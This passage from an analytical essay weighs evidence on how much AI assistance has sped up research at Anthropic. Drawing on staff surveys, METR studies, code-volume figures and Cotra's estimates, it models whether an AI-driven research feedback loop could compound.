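The fourfold uplift is the weakest number in the calculation, because it comes from what employees said about themselves. The estimate also combines figures for two different models, since Anthropic published the fourfold uplift with Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for the uplift to be literally true, Anthropic would have to value AI assistance as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings, thinking and writing, with no loss of quality. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

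People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their own work. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, but the developers believed the tools had made them faster. The trial provides little evidence about the much better agents of late 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and objected that the company's survey of model use had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could influence the answers.

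Measuring how much code people produce avoids relying on self-assessment, but it has other problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone must still have made the company's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which could easily be wrong because agents tend to write long code. Some of Kwa's colleagues reject the conclusion.

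In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's finding that the pace of AI progress has doubled to estimate how much AI has increased research labour. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If AI speeds up only the improvement of algorithms, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight and AI speeds up only labour, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or about four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because the easier ideas run out sooner at the higher pace. Anthropic's employees, asked informally, put their current uplift at about twelvefold.

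The scores support the first step. If the ECI conversion holds for Anthropic's version, a rise of 15.5 AECI points a year corresponds to an 11-fold yearly increase in effective computing power, and a rise of 28.8 points to an 84-fold increase. If training computing power grew about 4.5-fold a year throughout, the yearly gain from algorithms rose from 2.4-fold to about 19-fold, which means it slightly more than tripled on a logarithmic scale.

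Inferring the labour uplift from algorithmic progress is much less certain. If labour had a weight of one third instead of one half, Cotra would have to cube the speed-up instead of squaring it, and the range would be 8- to 27-fold before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. The close match with the employees' twelvefold figure is therefore partly luck. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the speed-up, which nostalgebraist disputes. On that view, much of the tenfold labour uplift never happened.

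| Evidence | Date | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial with open-source developers | 2025 | Below 1 |
| Anthropic staff, about Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 4 |
| METR's survey of technical workers | May 2026 | 1.4–2 |
| Kwa, from the amount of code | July 2026 | Above 2 |
| Cotra, from the doubled pace | November 2026 | About 10 |
| Anthropic staff, informally | November 2026 | About 12 |

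The figures come from different people and measure different things, so they don't form a proper trend. But they all suggest that AI is becoming more useful to researchers, and it would be surprising if it were no more useful in late 2026 than in early 2025.

### Whether later data change the result

An average over 16 points can understate the current strength of the feedback loop. Suppose AI gave researchers no help during the first eight points, and the whole fourfold uplift came in the last eight. The average would still be 9% per point, but the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow in this way because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

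Taken at face value, the figures reported by Anthropic's staff show faster research but not a stronger loop. Their November figure, twelvefold, is about what the calibration required over 16 points, but Anthropic's models had improved by many more points by then. Between the staff's fourfold report in April and the twelvefold report in November, AECI scores would have risen by about 17 points at the new pace. A threefold increase over 17 points is under 7% per point, less than the original 9%.

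If the April figure was too high, the loop has strengthened more. If the true uplift rose from twofold in April to tenfold in November, the increase is about 10% per point. If it started at 1.5-fold, the increase is about 12%. Both are below the 15% threshold that applies if r is 1, so in that case the central conclusion still holds, though by a smaller margin than the original calculation suggested. Both estimates count only the researchers' speed and ignore the experiments they have to wait for. If r is 1.89, the threshold is only about 8%, and both scenarios would exceed it unless experiments held research back.

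Studies of particular tasks also suggest that AI's help is spreading unevenly across research tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they fail most of the complex debugging problems in the same evaluations. If debugging holds up the research, faster optimisation may soon add little. Cunningham and colleagues also mention informal reports that AI working alone on an algorithm often finds the easy improvements and then stalls.

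### What a doubled pace implies about the gain

METR's estimate allows a rougher check without a survey. The guess that 80% of the speed-up comes from AI is meant to separate the effect of the loop from that of the outside push, as a reading like Fermi's requires. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one.

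A loop with a constant gain g eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − g). If Anthropic has already reached that final pace, a factor of 1.72 means a gain of about 0.42. But some of the effect may not have happened yet, because better models can't help build their successors until they are in use. If the loop has completed only one trip, the pace has been multiplied by 1 + g, and the gain is 0.72. The table applies the same 80% to the range of METR's estimates.

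| Measured speed-up | Part due to AI | Gain after many trips | Gain after one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 0.60 | 1.52 |

The gain exceeds 1 only when the highest estimate is combined with the longest delay. The central results fall on either side of the calibration's 0.56, but the agreement means little because both numbers are so uncertain. If nostalgebraist is right that AI caused hardly any of the change, the gain is close to zero in every row.

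So a doubling is compatible with a loop that never runs away. With a constant gain of 0.42, Anthropic's scores would eventually rise at a steady rate about 1.7 times the old one, as long as staff and computing power kept growing as before. Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year applies only if the acceleration compounds, which requires the gain to rise above 1.

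The gain may still rise above 1. It was presumably near zero when AI could not help with research, so it must have risen to reach even 0.4, and it should rise further as AI takes over more tasks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding too. The scores since October 2025 lie roughly along a straight line, as they would with a constant gain below 1. They would look much the same early in a slow runaway, and one year of irregular model releases is too short to tell the difference.
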